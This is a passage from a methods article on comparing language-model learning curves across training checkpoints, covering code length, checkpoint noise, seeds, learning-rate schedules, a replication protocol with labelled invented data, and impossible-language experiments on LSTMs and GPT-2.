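The choice of period matters just as much. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* averages results over the second half of training to smooth out fluctuations. For one model, initial training on artificial bracket sequences appeared to improve BLiMP accuracy by 2.93 points at step 10,000, but the average effect over six checkpoints was a loss of 0.28 points. Late averages suit a study of lasting benefits, but they can miss differences in learning speed. For the two modes above, the mean gap over the second half of training is only 0.4 points.

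**Prequential code length.** This measure adds up the loss as the data arrive. It comes from data compression. Imagine a sender and a receiver who have identical untrained networks. The sender encodes the first batch of data using the network's predictions, which takes many bits because the predictions are poor. Both then train their networks on that batch in exactly the same way, and the sender encodes the second batch with the improved network. After *n* batches the total length in bits is

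*L* = −log₂ *p*₀(*x*₁) − log₂ *p*₁(*x*₂) − … − log₂ *p*ₙ₋₁(*x*ₙ)

where *x*ᵢ is the *i*th batch and *p*ᵢ₋₁ is the probability that the network gives it after training on all the earlier ones. A network that learns sooner produces a shorter code.

Suppose that the surprisal of the word affected by one pattern is 5, 1, 1 and 1 bits in four successive batches, and that for another pattern it is 5, 5, 3 and 1 bits. Both end at 1 bit, but the surprisals add up to code lengths of 8 and 14 bits. If the text is so unpredictable that 1 bit per batch is unavoidable, subtracting this leaves 4 and 10 bits as the part due to having to learn each pattern. The subtraction matters when one pattern can become more predictable than the other.

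Voita and Titov applied code length to probing in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020). They were responding to a ceiling-like problem, in which probes could be about as accurate on meaningless random labels as on real linguistic ones. Code length also reflects how much data a probe needs before it becomes accurate, so it can distinguish cases where accuracy is similar.

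In Saxe and colleagues' network, the loss from a mode is proportional to (*s* − *a*)². The stronger mode starts with nine times as much of this squared error as the weaker one. Only because of this difference does it look harder to learn when the error is summed over training, which gives 10.5 for the stronger mode and 2.95 for the weaker one. Dividing each sum by the mode's *s*² gives the figures in the table, which show the stronger mode as easier to learn, as expected. Summed losses for two grammatical patterns need a similar correction if an untrained network is much worse at predicting one of them.

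The advantage of code length is that only its unavoidable part keeps growing once a network has learned the pattern. Longer training therefore does not shrink the difference in code length the way it shrinks the mean gap. The sum should include the loss on a batch only if the network has not seen that batch before, so when a network goes through its text repeatedly, as Chang and colleagues' models did, only the first pass counts.

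### Curves that cross

For the curves above, every measure that shows a difference favours the same mode. When curves cross, the measures may conflict. The accuracies in this table are invented.

| Training step | Pattern A | Pattern B |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 60% | 50% |
| 2,000 | 75% | 52% |
| 3,000 | 82% | 60% |
| 4,000 | 85% | 78% |
| 5,000 | 86% | 92% |
| 6,000 | 86% | 95% |
| 7,000 | 86% | 90% |
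| 8,000 | 86% | 84% |

Pattern A reaches 75% first, has the higher average over all eight checkpoints (81% against 75%) and has the higher final score. Pattern B is the only one to reach 90%, and it has the higher best score and the higher average over the second half of training (90% against 86%). These measures are all valid for different purposes. A researcher interested in early learning would compare when each pattern first reaches 75%, while someone who can stop training at step 6,000 would compare the best scores.

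Dang, Just and Jia (2026) report a real case of this kind in *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning*, though they compared two datasets rather than two patterns. Larger models wrote several answers to each mathematics problem, and the researchers fine-tuned smaller models on one answer per problem. One dataset used the answer to which the smaller model assigned the highest probability before fine-tuning, and the other used the answer with the lowest. Training lasted five epochs, with four checkpoints in each. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, averaged over ten tests, most of them in mathematics.

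| Measure | Most probable answers | Least probable answers |
|---|---|---|
| Best score in the first epoch | 44.09 | 37.05 |
| Mean over all 20 checkpoints | 43.4 | 41.9 |
| First checkpoint at 44 or above | epoch 0.25 | epoch 2.25 |
| First checkpoint at 45 or above | epoch 2.75 | epoch 2.25 |
| Best score | 45.41 | 46.19 |
| Final score | 43.52 | 43.20 |

Raising the criterion by one point changes which pattern reaches it in fewer steps. The patterns' order by best score also differs from their order by final score, although the final scores differ by only 0.3 points.

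Dang and colleagues distinguish two ways in which the less probable answers could be better. With *peak accessibility*, their best score at any checkpoint is higher than the best score of the more probable answers. With *persistent superiority*, they score higher at every checkpoint after the first epoch. Qwen2.5-7B meets the first condition but not the second, since the less probable answers scored higher at only 5 of the 16 later checkpoints.

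For Qwen3-8B, a newer and slightly larger model, Dang and colleagues conclude that both conditions hold. The less probable answers led at all 12 checkpoints from epoch 2.25 onward, and their best score was 70.69 against 66.64. But the second condition fails by the stated definition, because the less probable answers were behind at the four checkpoints from epoch 1.25 to epoch 2. It holds only if the late period begins at the crossover, which weakens the condition to requiring that the curves never cross back. Researchers who want to test persistent superiority therefore need to choose the start of the late period before they see the curves.

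Best scores also tend to be higher when scores fluctuate more. The highest of 20 independent readings is on average about 1.9 standard deviations above their mean. If two curves have the same mean but standard deviations of 1 and 2 points, their expected best scores differ by almost 2 points. Qwen2.5-7B's scores varied more with the less probable answers, which may partly explain its higher peak with those answers. Choosing the best checkpoint separately for each test makes this problem worse. Dang and colleagues did this for their main results, and they point out that the ten scores may therefore come from different checkpoints, in which case no single model achieved them all.

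A model may also reach a high score and then lose it as training continues. *GlyphBench* (2026) trains a language model to play the game Snake by rewarding it for good play. One combination of settings reached the highest peak on every difficulty level and then collapsed. On the easy level, its average reward fell from 0.613 to 0.015.

Some declines are part of normal learning. In Saxe and colleagues' deep network, every mode rises steadily, but the network's prediction about a single fact can rise and then fall, which never happens in shallow networks. For a while, the deep network predicts that a salmon can fly, because it learns that salmon are animals before it learns to separate fish from birds. The bird-fish mode then corrects the error. A test of that one fact would show the network getting worse before it got better, even though its overall error was steadily falling.

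Renduchintala and Bhatia trained a 124-million-parameter model on 10 billion tokens and plotted learning curves for all 67 sets in BLiMP, a grammar test. On one set about reflexive pronouns, accuracy rose early in training, then gradually fell, and ended well below chance. Such a curve can arise without any change in the data, as it does in the linear network, but nobody has shown that the same mechanism explains this one.

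### Learning curves for a million tokens

Chang and colleagues applied several measures of learning to individual words in their contexts. They trained five models with the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 architecture, each with a different seed and data order. From text that the models had not seen in training, they sampled 100,000 sequences and ten tokens from each. They then computed the surprisal of all million tokens at every checkpoint, fitted a smooth curve to the results for each token, and described its learning with five numbers:

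- **Final surprisal** is the average over the last quarter of training.
- **Variability within a run** is the standard deviation of surprisal over the same period.
- **Age of acquisition** is the logarithm of the step at which the fitted curve first gets half-way from chance to its own lowest point.
- **Forgettability** is the sum of all the rises in the fitted curve. A curve that fell to 4 bits, rose to 7, fell to 3 and ended at 5 would score 3 + 2 = 5 bits.
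- **Variability across runs** is the average squared distance between the curves that the five models produced for the same token.

All five were positively correlated. Tokens with high final surprisal tended to be learned later, fluctuate more and be forgotten more. But the correlation between final surprisal and forgettability was only 0.62, so tokens with similar final surprisal could have very different learning histories. For example, 269 tokens were among both the 5% most forgotten and the 5% with the lowest final surprisal. In 92% of these cases, surprisal jumped by more than 2.5 bits and later recovered, which the final score would not show.

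These rises and falls recurred across runs. A token's curve in one run was typically closer to the same token's curve in another run than to the curves of 99.93% of other tokens. Each of the five models saw the text in a different random order, so the sentences in any one batch cannot explain a jump that happens in all five. Chang and colleagues infer that some things become learnable only after the model has reached a certain state.

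Part of the explanation may be that the models passed through stages. Their predictions were closest to plain word frequencies at around step 1,000, then to predictions based on sequences of two words, then three, four and five. A word that is common overall but unlikely in a particular context would look well predicted in the first stage and worse afterward. Chang and colleagues therefore caution that "forgetting" need not make a model worse. Its predictions may have become more accurate overall while giving less probability to the word that happened to occur.

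Age of acquisition can mislead for a related reason, because its threshold is half-way between chance surprisal and the lowest surprisal on a token's curve. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, chance surprisal is 15.6 bits. If the curve falls to 3.6 bits, the half-way point is 9.6 bits, which is a real improvement over chance. If the curve never falls below 15 bits, the half-way point is 15.3 bits, and the model may reach it almost at once without learning anything useful.

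This happened in practice. Chang and colleagues examined 122 tokens that were among both the earliest 1% to be acquired and the 1% least predictable from the four tokens before them. For 96% of them, surprisal never fell more than 5% below chance. A criterion relative to a curve's own best value therefore needs a check that the best value is well below chance. A fixed criterion avoids the problem, but it gives no age of acquisition to tokens that never reach it.

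### Easy or merely common

A network may learn a pattern early because the pattern itself is easier for the network to learn, or because the training text contains many examples of it. This ambiguity is the frequency confound of the one-run design.

Saxe and colleagues' equations show how strong the effect can be. They assumed inputs of equal weight, but it takes only a small extension to include frequency. Suppose an association has strength 1, occurs in a fraction *p* of the examples and overlaps with nothing else. Its learning equation becomes

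τ d*a*/d*t* = 2*pa*(1 − *a*)

An association that occurs a third as often therefore takes three times as long to learn. With the same starting value as before, an association present in every example is half learned at time 3.45, and one present in a third of the examples is half learned at time 10.4. At time 10, the common one is complete and the rare one has reached 44%. Yet neither is harder than the other, since their learning curves are identical when plotted against the number of times each association has appeared in training.

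Rarer associations also take proportionally longer to learn in a shallow network. Depth therefore explains why stronger modes are learned faster in the earlier example, but not why common associations are.

In Chang and colleagues' models, frequent tokens reached lower surprisal, and the models learned them earlier, more stably and with less forgetting. The researchers used regression to separate this effect from others. They began with the token's frequency and added five more predictors one at a time:

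- how probable the token was given the four tokens before it
- the length of the context
- how common the words in the context were
- how varied the token's contexts were across the training text
- the token's part of speech

Frequency and the probability based on four preceding tokens mattered far more than the rest. Frequency alone explained 8.3% of the variation in forgettability, and the four-token probability explained another 14.9%. The frequency of the context words explained less than 3% of the variation in any measure, even before the researchers accounted for the other predictors.

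For some of the smaller effects, faster learning went with higher final surprisal. Models learned words in common contexts slightly faster and more stably, but the final surprisal of those words was higher, perhaps because common contexts allow more possible words. Surprisal also stayed high for interjections, although the models learned them early. After accounting for the other predictors, nouns took longer to learn than verbs and adjectives but reached lower final surprisal, so a ranking by final surprisal would have put nouns ahead.

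The regression has limits in removing the confound. The researchers entered frequency first, so the regression attributed to frequency any variation it shared with later predictors, and frequency overlaps considerably with the four-token probability (the correlation is 0.63). The method also assumes roughly linear relationships and can adjust only for properties the researchers measured.

Adding examples of the rarer pattern or using the two-run design controls for frequency more directly. Plotting each pattern's score against the number of examples of that pattern seen so far, instead of the training step, takes less work. In the simple linear case, this removes the confound entirely.

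Counting examples of a pattern in real text requires deciding what qualifies as one. *These sketches* is an example of determiner-noun agreement, but a network may also learn something about number from places where *these* and *sketches* occur separately. Similarly, it may learn about a rare construction from common ones that resemble it. Two patterns with equal counts may therefore differ in how much useful evidence the text contains for each.

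Frequency is a confound when we want to study a learner's inductive bias, which is its tendency to learn some patterns more readily than others from comparable evidence. If we instead want to know when a model trained on ordinary English will master *let alone*, the phrase's rarity is part of the answer.

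## When a gap between checkpoints is evidence

Two learning curves can separate for reasons other than frequency, even when neither pattern is easier to learn. The gap may come from the training schedule, fluctuation between checkpoints, or chance variation in a single run. How researchers choose and space their checkpoints can also create or hide a gap.

### Unfinished learning-rate schedules

The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. Developers usually raise it during a short warm-up and then lower it until the end of the run, because large steps speed up early learning and small ones let the weights settle. A checkpoint from the middle of a run comes before most of this settling.

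In *EvoLM*, Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) measured how much performance is lost when a checkpoint comes from an unfinished schedule. They trained models on 20 billion and 40 billion tokens with complete schedules, and compared them with checkpoints at the same token counts from a 160-billion-token run. The table's general score is an average over six multiple-choice tests. The MATH columns give the share of easy competition problems that a model, after brief fine-tuning on questions and answers, solved in at least one of 16 attempts.

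| Model | General tests | MATH level 1 | MATH level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 billion tokens, complete run | 46.43% | 17.85% | 15.10% |
| 20 billion tokens, checkpoint of longer run | 46.07% | 11.44% | 12.64% |
| 40 billion tokens, complete run | 49.38% | 17.96% | 14.88% |
| 40 billion tokens, checkpoint of longer run | 49.06% | 9.38% | 8.72% |

The checkpoints scored lower than the complete runs in every column. The gap was less than 0.4 points on the general tests, which could be noise, but it was 6.4 and 8.6 points on level 1 of MATH. The checkpoints also give a misleading picture of progress, because their level 1 score falls by two points between 20 and 40 billion tokens while the complete runs stay at about 18%.

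Qi and colleagues therefore warn against using mid-run checkpoints in place of smaller finished models. If a skill is missing at the 40-billion-token checkpoint, it may be wrong to conclude that 40 billion tokens are too few to learn it, because a complete run of that length might have succeeded. It is safer to claim that one network learned pattern A before pattern B, since both scores come from the same weights at the same point in the schedule. *ZEMA* (2026), which compares two training algorithms, draws the same distinction. Both algorithms follow the same schedule, so comparing them 0.4 billion tokens into a 3.2-billion-token run is fair, even though a complete 0.4-billion-token run would produce different scores.

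However, a shared schedule does not guarantee an equal penalty. In Qi and colleagues' results, the same unfinished schedule lowered scores by 0.3 points on one kind of test and 8.6 on another, so it might also hold back one grammatical pattern more than another. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* includes a limited check of this. It compares models with and without initial training on artificial bracket sequences, and averages the benefit on general tests over six late checkpoints. Only the last checkpoint came after the learning rate had dropped. Leaving it out reduced the average benefit from 0.83 to 0.64 points for the smallest models and changed it by at most 0.06 for the larger ones.

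A shared learning rate can also bias a comparison. *Selective Weight Decay Opens Two Mismatches* (2026) reports that older checkpoints had an advantage over younger ones when all used the same small learning rate. The advantage disappeared at the best rate, because the younger checkpoints gained more from larger steps. In a two-run comparison, the chosen rate may similarly suit one language better than the other, so the comparison is worth repeating at a second rate.

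Warm-up also affects the timing of early learning. Pythia's learning rate rises for the first 1,430 steps, and *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (Wang, Tang and Qi, 2026) leaves this period out of its analysis of how the model's weights move. Yao and colleagues' Pythia model learned agreement between steps 512 and 2,000, as the warm-up was ending. A longer warm-up might have delayed this even if agreement were no harder to learn.

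For claims about finished models, the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a way to produce them from different points in a single training run. The model's developers raised the learning rate for 2,000 steps and then held it constant. Whenever they needed a finished model, they copied the current weights and lowered the rate to zero on the copy, while the main run continued unchanged. Longer decays gave better results over the range they tested, so copies taken at different points should use decays of equal length. The tokens used in the decay also count towards a copy's training data.

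### Fluctuation between neighbouring checkpoints

Scores fluctuate between checkpoints even when a model is no longer improving much, and the bracket-sequence study shows how misleading this can be. The study included 12 comparisons on BLiMP, one for each combination of four training texts and three model sizes. The researchers calculated the effect of the bracket training in two ways, first from the final checkpoint alone, at step 10,000, and then as an average over the six checkpoints from step 5,000 onward.

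The two estimates had opposite signs in six of the 12 comparisons and differed by 1.5 points on average. The largest reversal was in the 500-million-parameter model whose 2.93-point gain at the final checkpoint became a 0.28-point loss when averaged over its six checkpoints. Only two of those checkpoints favoured the bracket training. Testing only the finished models would have shown a sizeable improvement in grammar.

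Six reversals out of 12 is what chance would produce, and most of the true effects were probably close to zero. The six averages that differed in sign from the final checkpoint were all smaller than 0.75 points, and the three averages above 1 point all had the same sign as the final checkpoint. On general tests, where the effects were larger relative to the noise, none of the 12 comparisons changed sign. A single checkpoint can therefore reveal a large gap but is nearly useless for detecting a half-point gap on BLiMP.

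The noise also varies greatly between patterns. In that 500-million-parameter comparison, the standard deviation of the effect across checkpoints was 0.7 points for determiner-noun agreement and 10.6 points for negative polarity items (words such as *ever* that need a suitable context). A five-point gap that would be far outside the usual fluctuation for agreement would therefore be well within it for negative polarity items.

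Even a long run can end on an unusual checkpoint. One three-billion-parameter model with bracket training fell from 79.5% on BLiMP after 84 billion tokens to 64.4% after 100 billion, while its average on general tests rose. Training stopped there, so nobody can tell whether the drop was temporary or lasting.

Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) studied this noise across 30 benchmarks in *Signal and Noise*. Over the last 30 checkpoints of a one-billion-parameter model, accuracy on ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, varied by up to 1.7 points. They calculated a signal-to-noise ratio for each benchmark by dividing the spread of scores between models by the fluctuation within a run. On benchmarks with higher ratios, small models' scores better predicted which training text would suit a larger model. Averaging over checkpoints consistently improved these predictions, and replacing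 accuracy with a continuous measure also helped.

Averaging scores across checkpoints works best where the curve is nearly flat. During a steep climb, an average mixes scores from before and after the pattern was learned, so a smooth curve fitted through all the points works better. When measuring steps to criterion, researchers can require the score to stay above the criterion at two or three successive checkpoints, so that one score that is high by chance isn't counted as reaching it.

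### Why the seed is the unit of replication

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, trained 45 additional Pythia models, with nine new seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Together with the originals, this gives ten runs per size. Each new seed changes the starting weights and the way the software packs documents into training sequences, but the collection of documents and all other settings stay the same.

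Accuracy on general tests followed much the same course in nearly every run, improving mostly after step 1,000. The models' individual answers varied more. The researchers measured agreement between seeds on two sets of science questions using Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Kappa peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, then fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. Two runs with the same overall score may therefore get different questions right, and scores on a test of one narrow pattern may vary more between seeds than overall scores do.

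Two of the 50 runs were outliers, both from models with 410 million parameters. Their training loss spiked, and their accuracy dropped suddenly. Anyone who trained only one model of that size would have had a one-in-five chance of getting an outlier. van der Wal and colleagues also sorted the checkpoints into five states using statistics of the weights. Stable runs moved through the states in order, while the outliers returned to earlier ones. Loss spikes and these reversals are useful reasons to exclude a run, because researchers can detect them without looking at the scores they want to compare.

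Claims about learnability are about what a kind of network tends to do, so they have to hold across runs. Checkpoints from one run share their starting weights and most of their training, so testing more of them only describes that run more precisely. The bracket-sequence researchers repeated one comparison with three seeds. On BLiMP's tests of quantifiers, such as *every* and *at least*, the bracket training changed accuracy by −8.7, +3.9 and −0.3 points for the three seeds, each averaged over six checkpoints.

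The three seeds give no evidence of an effect when each seed counts as one observation. Their average is −1.7 points, with a standard error of 3.7. The first seed alone looks convincing because its effect averaged −8.7 points across six checkpoints, with a standard deviation of 5.6. Treating those checkpoints as independent gives a standard error of 2.3, which puts the average nearly four standard errors from zero.

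A formula shows what each kind of repetition contributes. Suppose the gap between two patterns varies between runs with standard deviation σ_run, and between checkpoints of one run with standard deviation σ_ckpt. The standard error of the average gap over *R* runs with *C* checkpoints each is

SE = √(σ_run²/*R* + σ_ckpt²/(*RC*))

If both standard deviations are 2 points, one run with 100 checkpoints has a standard error of 2.0 points, while five runs with six checkpoints each have a standard error of 0.97 points. The second plan needs less than a third as many tests but five times as much training. Adding checkpoints does not reduce the first term, and it reduces the second by less than the formula implies because neighbouring checkpoints are not independent.

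The number of seeds needed depends on the pattern being tested. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (2025) reports that predictions from different runs converge faster and more reliably for frequent tokens and function words than for rare tokens and content words. Tests that depend on rare content words will therefore probably need more seeds. Fluctuation within a single run can help identify noisy tests. Heineman and colleagues found that benchmarks whose scores fluctuated more late in a run also varied more between starting weights (*R*² = 0.82) and between data orders (*R*² = 0.86). These correlations don't show that variation within a run is as large as variation between runs.

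Researchers can also separate the effects of starting weights and data order. EleutherAI, the research group behind Pythia, has released 160-million-parameter versions of the model that differ only in their starting weights. Varying the seed doesn't show what would happen with different training text or test items, so a general claim about a pattern requires varying those too.

### How far apart to save checkpoints

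Pythia has 154 checkpoints per run: the untrained network at step 0, ten at powers of two from step 1 to step 512, and 143 at every 1,000 steps from step 1,000 to step 143,000. These ten early checkpoints are logarithmically spaced, each at twice the step of the one before. This suits early training, when a network may change as much between steps 100 and 200 as it later does between steps 10,000 and 20,000.

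A gap between checkpoints is weakest as evidence where the checkpoint spacing changes. Between steps 512 and 2,000, when Yao and colleagues' model learned agreement, the only public checkpoint is at step 1,000. If two patterns pass the criterion between steps 1,000 and 2,000, their order is unknown. If one passes between 512 and 1,000 and the other between 1,000 and 2,000, the true gap could be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly 1,500 steps. Only about seven of the 143 evenly spaced checkpoints fall in the first 4–5% of training, where Bunzeck and Zarrieß saw most of the gains in grammar.

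Researchers who train their own models can save more checkpoints where they need them. If each checkpoint comes 10% later than the previous one, about 50 will cover the period from step 100 to step 10,000, compared with Pythia's 13. Researchers who use public models face a trade-off between model size, number of seeds and number of checkpoints, as the table shows. The figures for the first four collections come from van der Wal and colleagues.

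| Collection | Parameters | Runs with checkpoints | Checkpoints per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 14 million to 12 billion | 1 per size | 154 |
| PolyPythias, with the original runs | 14 million to 410 million | 10 per size | 154 |
| MultiBERTs | one size (BERT-base) | 5 | 28 |
| GPT-2 runs released in 2021 | 124 million and 355 million | 10 in all | 600 |
| Heineman and colleagues | 1 billion | 20 | about 160 |

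### Choosing a checkpoint after seeing the results

The more checkpoints a researcher tests, the more likely it is that at least one will show a gap by chance. Suppose two patterns are equally easy for the network, and a researcher tests for a difference at 20 checkpoints, with a 5% chance of a false alarm at each. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Correlation between checkpoints lowers this figure, but it can also make a false gap last for several checkpoints and look like a real phase of learning.

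*A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (Nishat, Lehmann and colleagues, 2026) lists checkpoint selection among the choices that can change which model appears better. The researchers used a held-out 5% of their data to choose between 624 training configurations, so they did not treat those data as an independent final test. The same principle applies to checkpoints. Researchers can choose a checkpoint using half of the seeds and measure the gap in the other half. They can avoid the choice by fixing the checkpoint in advance or using a measure of the whole curve.

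Sometimes the training software determines which checkpoints are compared. *Checkpoint Reload Explains Most of the Measured State Gap* (2026) describes a training program that stored a network's internal states during its last validation pass and then reloaded the checkpoint with the best validation score. Any comparison of the stored states with newly computed ones was therefore between two different checkpoints. The researchers saved the last checkpoint before the reload, tested both checkpoints, and found that most of the apparent gap came from the reload.

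### Runs that never reach the criterion

When a score is still below the criterion at the end of training, the number of steps to criterion is unknown but larger than the length of the run. Statisticians call such a value censored. Leaving out these runs removes the slowest runs from the comparison and makes a difficult pattern look easier to learn.

Suppose that three of five runs reach the criterion, at steps 3,000, 4,000 and 5,000, and the other two don't reach it within 10,000 steps. The average of the three known values is 4,000. The median of all five is 5,000, however long the other two runs would have taken. If more than half of the runs fail, the median is unknown too, and the share of runs that reached the criterion by a fixed step is a better summary. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, can compare two patterns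 using all of the runs.

Lowering the criterion until every run passes is another form of choosing after seeing the results. Training longer is better if the curve is still rising. But some patterns are never learned, like the reflexive pronouns on which Renduchintala and Bhatia's model ended well below chance. A report should distinguish these from patterns that are learned late.

### A protocol

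1. State the claim, including the patterns, the type of network and the training text. Decide whether it concerns the order of learning within a run or the abilities of finished models of different sizes.
2. Train one pilot network to find out when the scores leave the floor and when they approach the ceiling. Use it to set the checkpoint spacing and the difficulty of the test, and leave it out of the final analysis.
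3. Before the main runs, write down the main measure, the criterion, the length of training, the smallest gap that would matter and the grounds for excluding a run.
4. Train at least six networks with different seeds under one learning-rate schedule. With six, a gap in the same direction every time has a probability of only 1 in 32 if either direction is equally likely. With five it is 1 in 16. In a two-run design, use the same six seeds for both languages.
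5. Test all checkpoints on the same items, and record a continuous score as well as accuracy.
6. Reduce each run to one number, such as the ratio of the two patterns' steps to criterion. Then calculate the average or median and its uncertainty across runs.
7. Repeat the analysis with a higher and a lower criterion, and with the number of examples seen in place of training steps. If the claim concerns finished models, lower the learning rate to zero on a branch from each relevant checkpoint and test the branches.
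8. Publish the curves for every seed, including excluded runs and runs that never reached the criterion.

### A worked analysis with invented data

Suppose a researcher trains six networks for 16,000 steps on the same text and tests each of them on patterns A and B. The checkpoints are at steps 1,000, 1,400, 2,000, 2,800 and so on, each about 1.4 times the previous one. The criterion is 80% accuracy at two successive checkpoints, and the table gives the first of the two. All the numbers are invented.

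| Seed | A reaches 80% | B reaches 80% | B's steps ÷ A's steps | Final score, A | Final score, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,400 | 2,800 | 2.0 | 98.6% | 98.4% |
| 2 | 1,000 | 2,800 | 2.8 | 98.9% | 98.2% |
| 3 | 1,400 | 2,000 | 1.4 | 98.1% | 98.6% |
| 4 | 2,000 | 5,600 | 2.8 | 98.4% | 97.9% |
| 5 | 1,400 | not by 16,000 | over 11 | 98.7% | 71.0% |
| 6 | 1,400 | 2,800 | 2.0 | 98.5% | 98.5% |

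In five of the six runs, the final scores differ by at most 0.7 points, and neither pattern consistently scores higher. B's average final score is 4.8 points lower, but nearly all of that difference comes from seed 5.

Pattern A reaches the criterion first in all six runs. By chance, the same pattern would come first in all six one time in 32. The median ratio is about 2.4, so B typically takes more than twice as many steps as A. This figure is rough because of the spacing between checkpoints. In seed 1, for example, A passed 80% somewhere between steps 1,000 and 1,400 and B between 2,000 and 2,800, so the true ratio could be anywhere from 1.4 to 2.8.

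Seed 5 belongs in the analysis. Its training loss shows no spike, so it meets none of the researcher's written criteria for exclusion. Excluding it would raise the chance of a unanimous result to one in 16 and remove the slowest run for pattern B.

The researcher then counts examples and finds that A occurs three times as often as B in the training text. Dividing each ratio by three gives the number of examples B needed for each one A needed. In seeds 1, 3 and 6, B needed fewer examples than A. In seeds 2 and 4 the result is 0.93, which is too close to 1 to show which needed fewer, given the spacing between checkpoints. In seed 5, B needed at least 3.8 times as many examples as A.

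These networks therefore learn A earlier from this text, but the results do not show that A would be easier if both patterns were equally common. To test that, the researcher could add examples of B until it is as common as A, then train six more networks.

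## Possible and impossible languages

Researchers have used checkpoint comparisons most extensively to test a claim about languages that no human could acquire naturally. In 2023 the linguist Noam Chomsky and two co-authors wrote in the *New York Times* that ChatGPT and similar programs "learn humanly possible and humanly impossible languages with equal facility". Chomsky holds that children are born with a universal grammar, which restricts the languages they can acquire and so lets them learn quickly. On this view, linguists can learn little about the human mind from language models if the models have no such restriction.

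The argument moves from an empirical premise, that models learn possible and impossible languages equally easily, to a conclusion about what models are good for. "Facility" means ease, so the premise is about how easily models learn, and equal scores at the end of training would not establish it. Bowers and Mitchell (2025) note in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* that the article linked this sentence to a single experiment.

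### An experiment on trained networks

The experiment was their own. Mitchell and Bowers (2020), in *Priorless Recurrent Networks Learn Curiously*, trained LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads a text word by word and keeps a running summary of it. The training text was about 90 million words of English Wikipedia, either unaltered or in one of three unnatural versions. To make these, they picked a random point in each sentence, inserted a marker there, and changed what followed:

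- In the reversed version, the rest of the sentence runs backwards.
- In the repeated version, a random word appears 23 times before the sentence resumes.
- In the shuffled version, a fixed substitute replaces every later word, as in a code.

They then tested subject-verb agreement across the marker. In the repeated version, for example, the network had to favour *barks* after *the dog*, the marker and 23 copies of *bark*.

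| Training text | Agreement accuracy | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Original English | 79.3% | 2.5 points |
| Reversed | 79.3% | 1.6 points |
| Repeated | 73.2% | 4.6 points |
| Shuffled | 75.6% | 1.7 points |

None of the differences was significant, and the scores are too far below 100% for a ceiling effect to explain this. But the 6.1-point gap between original and repeated text has a standard error of about 5 points, so the true gap could be zero or as large as 15 points.

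Mitchell and Bowers tested the networks only after 40 passes through the text and did not plot learning curves, so their results show only how well the networks performed at the end of training. A network that learned reversed agreement half as fast as ordinary agreement could have produced the same results. The experiment therefore gives little support to the claim that networks learn both equally easily.

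Mitchell and Bowers also compared which weights mattered most for each prediction. Predictions for the ordinary and reversed versions of a sentence relied on much the same weights, with a typical similarity of about 0.7, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. They contrast this with a 2003 brain-imaging study by Musso and colleagues, who taught German speakers real and invented rules of Italian and Japanese. Activity in Broca's area, a brain region involved in language, accompanied learning of the real rules but not of the invented ones.

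### GPT-2 and twelve impossible languages

Kallini and colleagues tested the claim during training. They made 12 impossible languages and three controls from the English text of the BabyLM competition, about 100 million words that approximate what a child hears. They trained five GPT-2 small models on each of the 15 for 3,000 steps, or ten to twelve passes through the text. The table shows one language of each type. GPT-2 splits *bookshelf* into the tokens *books*, *he* and *lf*.

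| Type | Control | Impossible version |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle, within groups of three tokens | He cleans his very messy books he lf . | his He cleans books very messy . he lf |
| Reverse, after a marker R | He cleans his very messy books R he lf . | He cleans his very messy books R . lf he |
| Hop, with the verb's ending S four words late | He clean S his very messy bookshelf . | He clean his very messy bookshelf S . |

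The other shuffles use larger groups, put all even-numbered tokens before the odd-numbered ones, or reorder the whole sentence. Some whole-sentence shuffles apply one fixed order to all sentences of the same length, and the most extreme draws a new random order for every sentence. Another reverse language puts the entire sentence in reverse order, and another hop language counts four tokens instead of four words.

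From about step 500, perplexity clearly separated many of the languages. Among the shuffle languages, random shuffling had the highest perplexity, followed by the shuffles that depend on sentence length and then the local shuffles, where larger groups had higher perplexity than smaller ones. Unaltered English had the lowest perplexity in this class throughout training. The reverse languages were much closer to their control, and the three hop languages barely differed.

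Because the hop rules affect only a small share of all tokens, Kallini and colleagues also measured surprisal at the markers, on 10,000 test sentences. They compared each marker's surprisal with that of the next word when the marker was removed. After *He clean*, a model that has learned the rule should assign much higher surprisal to *his* than to the marker S.

The control was ahead on both measures throughout training, and counting tokens was easier for the models than counting words. The control's markers are not inherently more predictable. By the time the marker was due, a model that had learned the token-counting rule would have seen the same subject and verb as in the control, plus four more tokens, so its average surprisal should be no higher. Counting words may add a little unavoidable uncertainty, because a fourth word that so far reads *books* could be complete or could continue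 as *bookshelf*.

The models reached these different scores with the same internal mechanism. Kallini and colleagues ran interchange interventions at every layer and token position, swapping in activations from a sentence with a plural subject and checking whether the model then gave the plural marker a higher probability than the singular one. In all three hop languages, the swap worked at the subject's position up to about the third of 12 layers. In later layers it worked at the last token before the marker, so the models had evidently moved information about the subject's number to the position where they predict the marker.

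The control learned to do this sooner than both counting languages, with intervention accuracy close to 100% by about step 1,500, half-way through training. An analysis of the finished models alone would have found one shared mechanism and missed the difference in timing. However, the intervention only compares the two markers with each other, so a model could pass without giving either marker a high probability at that position. It shows when the models could carry the subject's number forward, and the surprisal tests show how well they had learned to place the marker.

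Kallini and colleagues also trained probes to recognise types of phrase, such as noun phrases, from the activations. Most models showed no clear differences. The exception was an extra set of models without positional encodings, the numbers GPT-2 uses to represent each token's position. Among these, probe accuracy was significantly lower for the partially reversed language until about step 2,000, when the difference disappeared.

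They suggest that GPT-2 favours information locality, the tendency of words that help predict each other to appear close together. The ranking of the local shuffles fits this, since shuffling within larger groups moves related words further apart.

### Gaps that no learner could close

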